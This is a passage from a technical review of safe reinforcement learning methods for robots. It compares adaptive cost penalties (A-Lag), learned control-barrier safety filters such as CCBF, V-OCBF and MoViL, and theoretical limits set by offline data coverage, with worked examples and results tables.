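Safe AD trained on the new histories does far better than the original, which earned negative returns in both running tasks and reached the goal in about 5 percent of CarGoal episodes. But the two versions also differ in training settings, test tasks and number of training tasks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the teacher.

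The student learns entirely from logged data, but few operators will have logs like these. Producing them requires writing a search procedure for each environment and, outside the grid world, training controllers in simulation. Even with its stronger experts, the teacher went over budget in 5 to 13 percent of episodes, depending on the environment, and the student learned to copy those episodes too.

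### A-Lag: a penalty that rises after costly episodes

Safe AD can respond to an expensive episode only in ways it learned during training. A-Lag, short for action-level Lagrangian, adds an explicit correction. Kwon and colleagues gave the network a second output, the cost head, which predicts the immediate cost $\hat c$ of each action. They trained it by squared error on the logged costs, without letting this training affect the rest of the network. At deployment, the program multiplies each action's probability by a factor that shrinks as its predicted cost grows:

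$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid h) \propto \pi(a \mid h)\, e^{-\lambda\, \hat c(h,a)} .$$

Here $h$ is the history, including the current state, and the multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, the policy is unchanged. For continuous actions, the head predicts cost as a quadratic function of the action, so a Gaussian policy remains Gaussian after the reweighting.

The same rule at the fork, with a predicted cost of 0.5 for the short route and 0 for the long one, gives the following:

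| Multiplier | Chance of taking the short route | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 8.4 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 36% | 7.4 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 17% | 6.7 | 0.08 |

With a multiplier of 2, the short route's weight is $0.6 \times e^{-1} = 0.22$ and the long route's is still 0.4, so the short route's share is $0.22/0.62$, or 36 percent.

Nobody has to choose the multiplier for each task. It starts at 0, and after each episode the program updates it from the episode's actual cost:

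$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{G_c(\tau_k) - B_0}{B_{\max}}, \quad \text{kept between } 0 \text{ and } \lambda_{\max} .$$

$B_0$ is the budget for each episode. An episode over budget raises the multiplier, and one under budget lowers it. Kwon and colleagues used training tasks to choose $\lambda_{\max}$ for each environment. They picked the largest tested value up to which the agent kept more than three quarters of its return, and set the step size $\eta$ equal to $\lambda_{\max}$.

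Suppose the robot at the fork has a budget of 0.20, with $\lambda_{\max} = \eta = 4$ and $B_{\max} = 1$. On its first run it has a 60 percent chance of taking the short route, as it would with no safety method. If it hits the hazard, the multiplier jumps to 3.2 and that chance drops to 23 percent. Each harmless run then lowers the multiplier by 0.8, so after four of them the chance is back to 60 percent. Over many runs the robot's average cost settles at about 0.198, just within the budget, and it takes the short route about 40 percent of the time. This is almost exactly the best policy for this budget, but the robot stays at this level only because it keeps hitting the hazard.

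### What a larger multiplier guarantees

For a fixed history, raising the multiplier never raises the average predicted cost of the next action. Kwon and colleagues prove this from the identity

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\lambda}\big[\hat c(h,a)\big] = -\,\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi_\lambda}\big(\hat c(h,a)\big) \le 0 .$$

Variance cannot be negative, so the average can only fall or stay the same. It falls fastest when the available actions differ most in predicted cost. If they all have the same predicted cost, the multiplier has no effect.

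Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is limited. It covers predicted rather than actual cost, and it holds the history fixed, even though a different action now changes the later history. The cost head also predicts cost only one step ahead. If the hazard on the short route were ten steps past the fork, turning either way would have an immediate cost of zero, and no multiplier would change the robot's choice. CAPS's critic predicts all future cost, so its prediction at the fork can in principle account for such a hazard.

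Tests with fixed multipliers confirm that the guarantee doesn't extend to whole episodes. In the two navigation tasks, a larger multiplier sometimes led to more episodes over budget. The cost head was trained only on actions the teacher took, so a strong penalty may push the agent toward actions whose predicted cost is unreliable.

### Results in five environments

Kwon and colleagues tested both agents on unseen tasks, for 50 episodes per task in the grid world (DarkRoom), 20 in navigation and 10 in running. Return is averaged over the last three episodes, and in PointGoal and CarGoal it equals the success rate. Costs are not divided by the budget.

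| Environment | Safe AD: return | A-Lag: return | Safe AD: cost | A-Lag: cost | Safe AD: episodes over budget | A-Lag: episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.894 | 0.832 | 3.85 | 3.45 | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| PointGoal | 0.173 | 0.164 | 10.04 | 9.69 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| CarGoal | 0.489 | 0.461 | 14.77 | 11.80 | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 | 218.5 | 3.70 | 3.59 | 12.3% | 15.8% |
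| Ant | 350.9 | 286.4 | 5.55 | 4.08 | 35.6% | 18.4% |

A-Lag has a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five environments and a lower final return in four. The cost differences in PointGoal and HalfCheetah are small enough to be due to chance. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag also goes over budget more often than Safe AD, but by smaller amounts.

Budgets varied between deployments and averaged 8 in DarkRoom, 30 in navigation and 7.5 in running. Every average cost in the table is well below the corresponding average budget, yet the agents exceeded their budgets in 12 to 36 percent of episodes.

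A-Lag's network was also trained separately, so some of its advantage over Safe AD could come from random variation in training. To check this, Kwon and colleagues ran the same network with the multiplier held at 0.

| Environment | Cost, multiplier at 0 | Cost, multiplier adapting | Over budget, multiplier at 0 | Over budget, multiplier adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 3.64 | 3.45 | 20.9% | 18.0% |
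| PointGoal | 10.20 | 9.69 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| CarGoal | 14.28 | 11.80 | 20.1% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 3.89 | 3.59 | 18.2% | 15.8% |
| Ant | 3.54 | 4.08 | 21.0% | 18.4% |

The multiplier accounts for most of the improvement in CarGoal and about half of it in DarkRoom. Ant showed the largest improvement in the main comparison, but the multiplier accounts for none of its drop in cost. The Ant network already had a lower cost than Safe AD before any correction, and the multiplier raised its average cost. With the multiplier, Ant exceeded the budget slightly less often, but by about 12 units each time instead of about 7.

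The result also depends on the training data. With half as many histories per task and five different mixtures of strong and weak experts, A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in 16 of 25 cases. On Ant with only weak experts, however, its cost was 18.95, compared with 6.15 for Safe AD. The multiplier seems to help somewhat in most settings, but an operator couldn't rely on it in a new setting without testing it there.

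It is also uncertain how much the feedback itself contributes. The adaptive multiplier gave lower costs in four environments than a fixed one chosen on training tasks, but a higher cost for Ant. However, the adaptive multiplier was often larger than the fixed one, and Kwon and colleagues didn't test a fixed multiplier equal to the adaptive one's average.

### A frozen network with one adjustable number

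A-Lag is a borderline case of alignment without parameter updates. The network's weights don't change, but the program learns the multiplier from experience during deployment, with the same kind of update that other methods use in training. A-Lag fits the definition used so far if the multiplier counts as memory, like the running total of cost in CAPS, but it doesn't fit the stricter definition used by Hossain and colleagues, who rule out collecting new data at deployment.

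The multiplier is probably easier to assess than the growing history for whoever has to approve the system. It is a single number with a known range and resets to 0 at the start of each deployment, so a tester can try the policy at several values in advance. The history can change the agent's behavior just as much, but it is much harder to test because it can take so many forms. A rule against learning in operation, like EASA's current position, might reasonably cover both.

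*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) provides theory for updating a multiplier during deployment. It gives the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region. A multiplier that keeps changing produces this behavior by sending the agent to whichever region it has neglected, while no fixed weighting of the three goals does so reliably. The paper proves that such an agent meets its constraints with probability one, but only as an average over an infinitely long run. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare, and that the trained policy is optimal for every value of the multiplier. The theorem doesn't apply to A-Lag because its policy isn't trained for different multipliers.

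*State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (Ko, Jeong and Hong, 2026) applies the idea to mobile phone networks. Its policy switches off cells to save energy, and the operator sets a target for the share of users with poor service. The policy takes the multiplier as an input, and the program adjusts it based on measured service while both neural networks' weights stay fixed. In simulations, the policy was paired with separately trained load-balancing software in 20 combinations, and the share of users with poor service came within 0.005 of the target in all of them. The task suits the method because a few minutes of slow data do little harm and the operator cares about the average.

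Ko and colleagues also show that the average error over any finite period follows from the net change in the multiplier and the corrections that keep it in range. By the same reasoning, A-Lag's average cost over $K$ episodes can exceed the budget by at most $B_{\max}/K$, as long as the multiplier is never cut off at $\lambda_{\max}$. This bound is 0.3 in DarkRoom, 2.5 in navigation and 1.5 in running. But an agent that keeps having accidents will push the multiplier past $\lambda_{\max}$, and then the bound no longer holds.

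### Paying for the first mistake

A-Lag corrects the agent's behavior only after the agent incurs a cost. The multiplier is 0 in the first episode, so the agent acts exactly as the uncorrected policy would. The share of episodes over budget drops after the first one in all five environments. The method therefore suits tasks where early violations do little harm, such as a robot scraping a wall, but not tasks where a single violation is unacceptable, such as surgery, where it could seriously injure a patient. A-Lag also needs cost measurements during deployment, so harm that no sensor records will not raise the multiplier.

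A cost critic can identify risky actions before the agent makes its first mistake. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to a frozen SCARED agent that makes an action less likely when its predicted future cost exceeds the remaining budget. The filter is not trained further at deployment. On Ant, it lowered average cost from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised return by 31 percent. In the two navigation tasks, however, cost was higher than SCARED's in the first one or two episodes. The critic also uses the agent's history, which contains little information about the new task at that point.

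An agent can also learn from predicted violations. In *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (Lakshminarayanan, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a frozen diffusion model trained on offline demonstrations proposes several plans at each step, and a program checks each one against the safety rules. If too many fail, the program strengthens a penalty on violations for the next step. This resembles A-Lag's update, but the feedback arrives before the robot moves. The program must be able to tell from a predicted path whether a plan breaks a rule, such as by passing through a newly placed obstacle. A robot that discovers hazards only by touching them, as in DarkRoom, can't make this check.

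## Safety filters learned from offline data

A safety filter is a separate module between a policy and the machine it controls. At each step, it passes on the policy's action if it is safe and otherwise substitutes the nearest safe action. The filter doesn't need access to the policy's weights, so one filter can protect several policies. A safety filter aims to prevent every violation, whereas CAPS's cost filter lets an agent accumulate cost up to a limit over an episode.

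### Barrier functions and the quadratic program

Many filters rely on a control barrier function (CBF), which gives each state a safety score $B(s)$. The score is zero or higher in the safe set and negative outside it. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the approach for car systems such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

The theory assumes that the state changes at a rate of $f(s) + g(s)a$, where $f$ is the system's own drift and $g$ is the effect of the action $a$. For $B$ to be a valid CBF, every safe state must have at least one available action that satisfies

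$$\nabla B(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+g(s)\,a\big) \ \ge\ -k\,B(s),$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which the score changes. Well inside the safe set the score may fall quickly, but at the boundary, where $B = 0$, it may not fall at all, so the system never crosses.

The filter finds the allowed action closest to the policy's own:

$$\min_{a}\ \|a - a_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the condition above and the limits of the motors.}$$

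This is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Castañeda and colleagues report that a computer can solve it about a thousand times a second.

Take a cart that moves toward a wall at speed $v$ from a distance $d$, and can brake or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². It needs $v^2/4$ meters to stop, so a suitable score is $B = d - v^2/4$, the distance left over after an emergency stop. With $k = 1$, the condition becomes $a \le -2 + 2B/v$. If the cart travels at 3 m/s and the policy wants to hold that speed ($a = 0$), the filter does the following:

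| Distance to wall | Score $B$ | Highest allowed acceleration | Filter's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 3.75 | 0.5 | 0 (unchanged) |
| 4 m | 1.75 | −0.83 | brake at 0.83 |
| 2.25 m | 0 | −2 | brake at 2 |
| 1 m | −1.25 | −2.83 | none satisfies the condition |

At 1 meter the cart hasn't touched anything, but it can no longer stop. Distance alone is therefore not a valid barrier function, because it gives a positive score to a state where a collision is unavoidable. Castañeda and colleagues identify this as one of the two main difficulties in designing a CBF. The designer first has to find a set in which the system can remain, and then a function that satisfies the condition on that set.

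### What makes a barrier hard to learn from logs

The cart's score was easy to write because we knew how well it brakes. If a wet floor halved its braking power, a cart at 2.25 meters would score 0 and still hit the wall at about 2.1 m/s. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a similar failure in simulated racing, where a hand-written barrier assumed a simpler vehicle than the one being driven. With that barrier as the filter, the car was unsafe in 29 to 35 percent of episodes. On 200 new track layouts, the planner was unsafe on 12 without a filter and on none with a filter that used learned dynamics and a learned barrier.

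Learning $B$ usually means training a network with three penalties. Leaving out their weights, Castañeda and colleagues' loss is

$$\sum_{\text{safe}}\big[\epsilon - B(s)\big]^+ + \sum_{\text{unsafe}}\big[\epsilon + B(s)\big]^+ + \sum_{\text{safe}}\big[\epsilon - \dot B(s,a) - kB(s)\big]^+ ,$$

where $[y]^+$ is $y$ if positive and 0 otherwise, $\dot B$ is the rate of change of the score, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. The penalties push safe states above zero, push unsafe states below zero, and enforce the barrier condition on logged actions.

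If the logs contain no unsafe states, the middle sum is empty. A network that gives every state the same score then has zero loss if that score is high enough, and the resulting filter never intervenes. Even with some unsafe examples, the loss doesn't constrain the scores of states far from the data.

Castañeda and colleagues' in-distribution barrier functions (iDBF) are trained on generated unsafe examples. The method picks actions to which a cloned policy assigns low probability, predicts the next state with a learned dynamics model, and labels that state unsafe. But an unlikely action in one run may lead to a state that another run visited safely, so the network can receive contradictory labels for the same state.

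### Conservative Control Barrier Functions

Conservative Control Barrier Functions (CCBF), a 2025 method, replace these labels with a softer penalty. An extra term in the loss lowers the scores of unfamiliar states near a logged safe state, relative to that state's score. For example, if the logged state scores 0.5, iDBF would push an unfamiliar neighbor below zero, while CCBF could leave it at 0.2 if nearby data suggests it is safe. The idea comes from CQL, which makes reward estimates pessimistic for unlogged actions.

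CCBF needs logs with states labeled safe or unsafe. It also needs a dynamics model for the quadratic program. The camera-based and Safety Gymnasium tests used a dynamics model learned from the logs.

The first test of the filters used a robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle. The filter received the robot's position in one version of the task and only an overhead image in the other. The table shows the results for a policy cloned from all the logs. The plain barrier is trained on labeled states and uses neither method's treatment of unfamiliar states.

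| Filter | Position: reached goal | Position: collided | Image: reached goal | Image: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 21.8% | 98% | 36% |
| Plain learned barrier | 95.2% | 0% | 68% | 6% |
| iDBF | 9.6% | 3.4% | 96% | 14% |
| CCBF | 95.4% | 0% | 86% | 0% |

With position inputs, the extra term made no real difference, since the plain barrier also prevented every collision. The term helped with image inputs, but zero collisions in only 50 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6 percent. When the filter instead protected a simple controller that steers for the goal, the robot still collided in 4 percent of runs and reached the goal in only 58 percent. An imperfect filter's performance depends on the policy it protects, because different policies rely on its scores in different states.

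The second set of tests used the Swimmer and Hopper velocity tasks, with five offline-trained policies for each.

| Filter | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: cost | Hopper: reward | Hopper: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 1.49 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Plain learned barrier | 0.26 | 2.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| iDBF | 0.39 | 5.1 | 0.35 | 2.23 |
| CCBF | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

CCBF reduced cost by more than half on both tasks and kept nearly all the reward. The other two filters made the Swimmer less safe than it was with no filter. With one policy, iDBF raised the Swimmer's cost from 1.65 to 11.75. The iDBF scores come from CCBF's developers, who found iDBF sensitive to its settings, so iDBF's inventors might have gotten better scores.

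The benchmark adds one unit of cost for each unsafe step, and the budget here was 20. CCBF's average on Swimmer was 0.59 of that budget, or about 12 unsafe steps per episode. This is a good score against the budget, but a poor one given that CCBF is designed to keep the system out of unsafe states altogether. CCBF's developers also chose the best settings separately for each of the three filters they averaged, along with the best training checkpoint.

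### V-OCBF: scoring the worst moment still to come

The CCBF loss evaluates each state mainly by its label and its neighbors. Value-Guided Offline Control Barrier Functions (*V-OCBF*; Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) instead passes information about failures backward through the logs. It starts from a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in failures. For a speed limit, the margin is the limit minus the current speed. Someone has to supply this function, because a log that records cost as 0 or 1 doesn't show how close the agent came to a violation.

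The barrier then satisfies a finite-difference update, which compares one time step with the next:

$$B(s_t) = \min\Big\{\ell(s_t),\ \max_{a} B(s_{t+1})\Big\}.$$

The score is the smallest margin the agent will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. A cart 1 meter from the wall and moving toward it at 3 m/s has a positive margin now, but it will crash whatever the agent does, so its score is negative. FISOR uses the same calculation with the sign reversed.

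As it stands, the update also accepts useless solutions, such as one sufficiently low score for every state. Tayal and colleagues rule these out with a discount:

$$B(s_t) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s_t) + \gamma \min\big\{\ell(s_t),\ B(s_{t+1})\big\}.$$

As in a discounted LDM, distant failures then count for less. Suppose the margin stays at 1 until an unavoidable failure, where it drops to −0.2. With their $\gamma$ of 0.99, the score is still negative at 18 steps before the failure but positive at 19. The filter would therefore treat states 19 or more steps before the failure as safe, even though the failure is already unavoidable.

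The discounted formula also drops the maximum over actions, because the network's score for the result of an unlogged action would be a guess. To recover some of the benefit of choosing the best action, Tayal and colleagues use expectile regression, which penalizes errors unequally:

$$L^{\tau}(y) = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(y<0)\big|\; y^2, \qquad y = \text{target} - B(s).$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, this loss is ordinary squared error, and $B$ learns the average outcome. With $\tau = 0.9$, the loss weights squared error nine times as heavily when the estimate is too low as when it is too high, so $B$ moves toward the best outcomes in the logs. Suppose a tenth of the logged drivers in some state braked in time (target 1) and the rest crashed (target −1). The average is −0.8, the 0.9 expectile is 0, and the 0.99 expectile is 0.83. $B$ thus learns that the state is survivable without scoring an unlogged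 action.

Using a high expectile works if good outcomes come from good actions. On the short route at the fork, though, half the runs hit the hazard whatever the robot does. With targets of 1 for a safe run and −1 for a hit, the 0.9 expectile is 0.8, so the filter would wrongly treat the route as safe, just as conditioning on a lucky outcome would.

Tayal and colleagues recognize the danger. On three velocity tasks, cost was zero with $\tau$ at 0.9 but rose on all three at 0.99, and reward fell. They say they therefore used 0.9 for their main experiments, but their main result for the vehicle task below matches the score they list for 0.99.

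### How well V-OCBF works

The main test was a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and steers around a round obstacle.

| Agent | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 48.9% |
| with a plain learned barrier | 92.5% |
| with iDBF | 92.9% |
| with CCBF | 93.6% |
| with V-OCBF | 98.3% |
| FISOR | 95.8% |

V-OCBF's collision rate was about a quarter of CCBF's. V-OCBF also earned the highest reward, but the task gives reward only while the vehicle remains collision-free, which favors safer agents. Few real operators would have logs as favorable as the ones used here. These logs came from 1,500 starting points spread evenly over the whole space, with random steering, so they covered most states and many ways of leaving them.

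In a second task, a boat had to avoid obstacles in a river whose current was up to twice the boat's top speed. A boat directly upstream of an obstacle can't stop, so it has to move sideways early, which makes it important to judge a state by what will happen later. V-OCBF was safe in 97.6 percent of episodes, compared with 88.4 percent for the plain barrier and 69.9 percent for CDT.

### The dynamics model that remains

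Tayal and colleagues correctly describe the barrier update as model-free, since training uses only logged transitions. But the filter as a whole needs a model, because solving the quadratic program requires computing how each possible action would change the score, which depends on $f$ and $g$. The researchers trained a separate network to estimate both from the logs and tested how much its accuracy matters.

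| Dynamics model in the quadratic program | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| True dynamics | 99.5% |
| Learned | 98.3% |
| Learned, half the training | 97.0% |
| Learned, a quarter of the training | 96.3% |

Replacing the true dynamics with the learned model raised the collision rate from 0.5 to 1.7 percent, although the paper calls the drop in safety modest. Using the learned model to train the barrier as well lowered safety to 94.6 percent, probably because the model made poor predictions for actions outside the logs.

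In another test, random noise in the filter's actions barely affected safety. Tayal and colleagues take this as evidence that the method tolerates errors in the dynamics model. The evidence is weak because random errors largely cancel out over many steps, while a model that overestimates braking power is wrong in the same direction every time.

Wang and Zhang's (2026) *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents MoViL, a method that uses neither a dynamics model nor a quadratic program. MoViL starts with the set of all states that break no rule. In each round, a classifier learns which logged states led safely to another state in the set, and MoViL removes most of the others. As with the LDM update, each round extends the check one step further ahead, and the process stops when the set stops shrinking. Two more networks then learn which actions lead into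 the final set.

At deployment, MoViL runs a cloned policy's action if both networks give it a score of at least 0.99. Otherwise, it compares that action with nine random variations of it and picks the one that a cost critic gives the lowest cost. The chosen action doesn't have to pass the 0.99 check, so the filter always returns an action, though it may be unsafe.

MoViL kept costs within the limit of 10 on all 17 Bullet Safety Gym and MetaDrive tasks, with an average cost of less than 0.5 per episode. Its average reward was also higher than FISOR's. This is one of the best results for a deployment-time method on these tasks, though Wang and Zhang tested the filter only with their own cloned policy, which had learned from high-reward runs with costs of at most 10. Under the stricter goal of no violations, MoViL's average cost was zero, to two decimal places, on five tasks.

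### No violations, or few enough

At the fork, a correct filter would always block the short route. Compared with the best policy for a budget of 0.20, this lowers the expected reward from 7.6 to 6 and the expected cost to zero, which is clearly the right trade for a surgical robot.

However, the stronger guarantee holds only if the learned score is right in every state the agent reaches, the dynamics model is accurate there, and a safe correction exists. Tayal and colleagues say that their barrier is not a formally verified certificate and that errors in either network can break the guarantee. In practice, therefore, learned filters also only reduce the rate of violations. Unlike CAPS, they keep no running total of cost, so an agent with a faulty filter doesn't become more cautious as violations accumulate.

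### When no correction exists

A safe correction may not exist even when the barrier looks reasonable. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that the quadratic program can become infeasible when the safety condition conflicts with the motors' limits. They give tests for linear systems that can certify in advance that a region is free of this problem, but learned barriers for walking robots have no such tests.

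V-OCBF handles these cases by adding a slack variable $\delta$, which relaxes the barrier condition with a penalty of $\lambda\delta^2$. Tayal and colleagues report that the slack stayed close to zero in their experiments. But the filter uses this penalty at every step, so it can relax the condition even when a full correction is available. With $\lambda = 1$, the cart 4 meters from the wall would brake at 0.58 m/s² instead of the required 0.83. With $\lambda = 100$, the difference almost disappears.

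### Filters that are too cautious

An overcautious filter can keep an agent safe by preventing it from doing its task. With $\tau$ at 0.5, V-OCBF's barrier reflects average logged behavior, and the Hopper agent earned a reward of 97. With $\tau$ at 0.9, it earned 770. The safety cost was zero in both cases.

Making a safety filter stricter doesn't always make the agent safer. MoViL keeps a state in its safe set only if enough of the logged behavior there continued safely. On DroneCircle, Wang and Zhang found that tightening this requirement at first lowered both cost and reward. When they tightened it further, reward kept falling but cost rose again.

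One way to test a filter is to apply it to a policy that already performs well and check whether it interferes needlessly. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applied the same camera-based filter for robot arms to a strong and a weak imitation-learned policy. The strong policy could work without unnecessary overrides.

### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar states

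A filter can also prevent a collision but leave the policy in a state its training data doesn't cover. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) studied this problem with diffusion policies trained on human demonstrations. A control barrier function (CBF) filter pushed the robot arm sideways, away from moving objects. Since the demonstrations contained no such detours, the policy often couldn't resume its task.

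Their alternative, PACS, keeps the arm on the path the policy planned and only slows or stops it. Before each move, PACS checks that the arm can still brake in time, given the fastest that nearby people or objects could move. The policy's inputs are camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so slowing the arm doesn't produce unfamiliar inputs.

| Task | CBF filter: success | PACS: success |
|---|---|---|
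| Lift (simulated) | 11% | 97% |
| Can (simulated) | 0% | 80% |
| Square (simulated) | 0% | 30% |
| Sorting blocks beside a person (real robot) | 43% | 80% |

The real robot succeeded about as often without a filter as with PACS, but every unfiltered run broke a safety rule, while PACS had no violations in these tests. The comparison with the CBF filter provides little evidence about how well a barrier can be learned, because that filter was conventional and used known robot geometry. A perfectly learned barrier could cause the same detours.

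The problem may be worse for a Decision Transformer, which takes its own past actions as input. After an override, its context contains an action it would not have chosen, and every later prediction depends on that action until it drops out of the context.

Braking along the planned path works only if the obstacle eventually moves, as a person's hand does. If someone leaves a box in the way, the arm stops in front of it and stays there. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such obstacles to future work. A drone or a running robot often can't stop safely, so its filter has to steer it somewhere else, whether or not the policy can act well there.

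## What offline data coverage allows a test-time method to guarantee

None of the 100 logged runs at the fork took the third route. Suppose the robot could be in one of two environments, A or B, that are identical on the short and long routes. In A, the third route is clear and gives a reward of 20. In B, it always leads to a hazard and gives no reward. Both environments would produce the same logs, so no analysis of the logs can show which one the robot is in.

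Suppose a method picks the robot's action using only the logs, what the robot observes at the fork, and perhaps some random numbers. If the fork looks the same in A and B, the robot takes the third route with the same probability $p$ in both. In B, this adds $p$ to its expected cost, so a method that guarantees that expected cost stays within a budget of 0.20 in both environments must keep $p$ at or below 0.20. With that limit, the robot earns an average of at most 8.8 in A, out of a possible 20. No such method can guarantee both safety in B and a near-best reward in A.

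Critics, world models, density estimates and learned barriers don't change this, because they are all learned from the same logs. A world model makes the same prediction for the third route in A and B, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. Similarly, Che argues that an algorithm cannot infer the best policy without data on the trajectories that lead to high reward.

The simplest way around the argument is never to take an unlogged action, which keeps $p$ at zero but gives up any reward the third route might have offered. Another is to use knowledge from outside the logs, such as a map or the known braking power of a robot arm, to rule out B. New observations also help. A camera at the fork might show the hazard, or the robot could try the third route once and remember the result, though in B that trial would cause an accident.

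Avoiding unlogged actions is safe only if the logged routes haven't changed. In a third environment, C, the long route flooded the week after logging ended, and every robot that takes it now incurs a cost of 1. The logs are the same as before, so a robot that relies on them still takes the flooded route. Any guarantee based on logs alone therefore assumes that the environment still behaves as it did during logging.

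Even if a route hasn't changed since it was logged, we can't be certain it is safe. If the long route had a 5 percent chance of a hazard on each run, there would still be a 13 percent chance that all 40 logged runs were clear.

### How error depends on coverage

Rashidinejad and colleagues calculate the least error that any method can achieve. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, they consider all problems in which the best action has a concentrability coefficient of at most $C^\star$, where $C^\star$ is 2 or more. With $N$ logged samples, every method has a worst case in which its expected reward falls short of the best action's by at least a constant times

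$$\min\left(1,\ \sqrt{\frac{C^\star}{N}}\right).$$

For a coefficient of 2.5 and 100 runs, the square root is about 0.16, and halving it requires four times as much data. If the coefficient is infinite, the expression is 1 no matter how many runs the logs contain. The same result applies to cost if we define the reward as one minus the cost.

Long tasks need far more data. With $S$ states and a discount of $\gamma$, the corresponding lower bound is of order

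$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C^\star-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3 N}} + \frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^2 N}.$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that if the coverage coefficient $C^\star$ is finite, a number of samples proportional to $|\mathcal{S}|H^2C^\star/\epsilon^2$ is enough to get within $\epsilon$ of the best policy over $H$ steps. For a discounted problem with 100 states, a coefficient of 2 and a discount of 0.99, suppose the highest possible return is 100. Ignoring constants, getting within 10 of the best return takes about a million logged steps, and getting within 1 takes about 100 million.

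Rarely logged actions are especially misleading. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and several others that give 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. If the logs contain only one trial of an inferior action and its reward was 1, that action has the highest average. They prove that for any sample size of at least 500, there are problems where choosing the action with the highest average gives an expected reward nearly 0.3 below that of the best action, even though the best action makes up more than 90 percent of the logs.

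Their remedy is pessimism. They subtract from each action's average reward a margin that shrinks as the action's count grows. For costs, we add the margin instead. The next table applies their formula at the fork with 95 percent confidence, after we add one harmless run on the third route to the logs.

| Route | Logged runs | Average cost | Margin | Pessimistic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
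| Long | 40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1.55 | 1 (the maximum) |

The long and third routes have the same average cost. The margin separates them, but it also puts the long route over a budget of 0.20, and it would take 60 clean runs to bring it within budget. CAPS, the policy-switching method of Chemingui and colleagues, uses no such margin when it compares its critic's estimate with the budget.

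Data that covers the features a network uses to describe states, but not the states themselves, is not enough in general, according to a lower bound that Che describes. With $d$ features and a horizon of $H$ steps, the number of samples needed can grow as $(d/2)^H$, which is about 95 trillion for ten features and 20 steps. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) succeeds with feature coverage, using a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, but it also assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in those features, which few robots would satisfy.

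### Coverage when there is a cost limit

A cost limit makes offline learning harder. Many constrained methods, such as RCDT, adjust a penalty on cost during training, so they need a cost estimate for every policy they try, including policies that the logs barely cover. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) point out in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* that bad estimates make the penalty updates unreliable.

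Their method, PDOCRL, represents where a policy spends its time as a reweighting of the logged state-action pairs, with no weight above $C^\star$. With $n$ logged transitions, the resulting policy's average discounted cost per step exceeds the limit by at most about

$$\varepsilon_n \approx C^\star\sqrt{\frac{\log(\cdots)}{n}}$$

with high probability, and its reward falls short of the best by no more than the same amount. The logarithm depends on how many functions the learner considers. At a discount of 0.99, an $\varepsilon_n$ of 0.01 per step allows the total discounted cost to exceed its limit by 1.

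The theorem assumes that the data covers an optimal policy, that the learner knows a bound on $C^\star$, and that some policy keeps its costs below the limits by a margin. The networks must also be able to represent the value functions of every policy the learner considers, which Ko, Tewari and Hong acknowledge is a strong condition. PDOCRL stayed within the cost limit on all eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks in their tests, with an average normalized cost of 0.30. But these networks did not achieve the near-optimal reward in the theorem. Their average reward was only 0.30, compared with 0.52 for cloning the safe runs, and they earned 0.03 or less on three tasks.

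PDOCRL trains a new policy, but its analysis is also relevant to frozen ones. Prompting, reweighting or filtering a frozen policy produces a different policy, and any guarantee depends on how well the logs cover the resulting policy. A policy that copies the logs may have a coverage coefficient near 1, but adding a filter that pushes it sideways around obstacles may make the coefficient very large.

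Staying with the logged behavior avoids this problem. *LexiSafe* (2026) bounds safety violations in terms of the dataset's size and the concentrability coefficient. When the safe policy is the one that produced the logs, the bound no longer depends on the coefficient. This helps an owner whose logs came from a safe controller, but not the owner of the robot at the fork.

More computation can't replace missing data either. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the error has two parts, one from learning on $n$ logged samples and one that shrinks as the algorithm runs for more rounds. Only more or better data reduces the first part. SAS can simulate more runs, but they all come from a world model trained on the same logs.

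### From dense to safe

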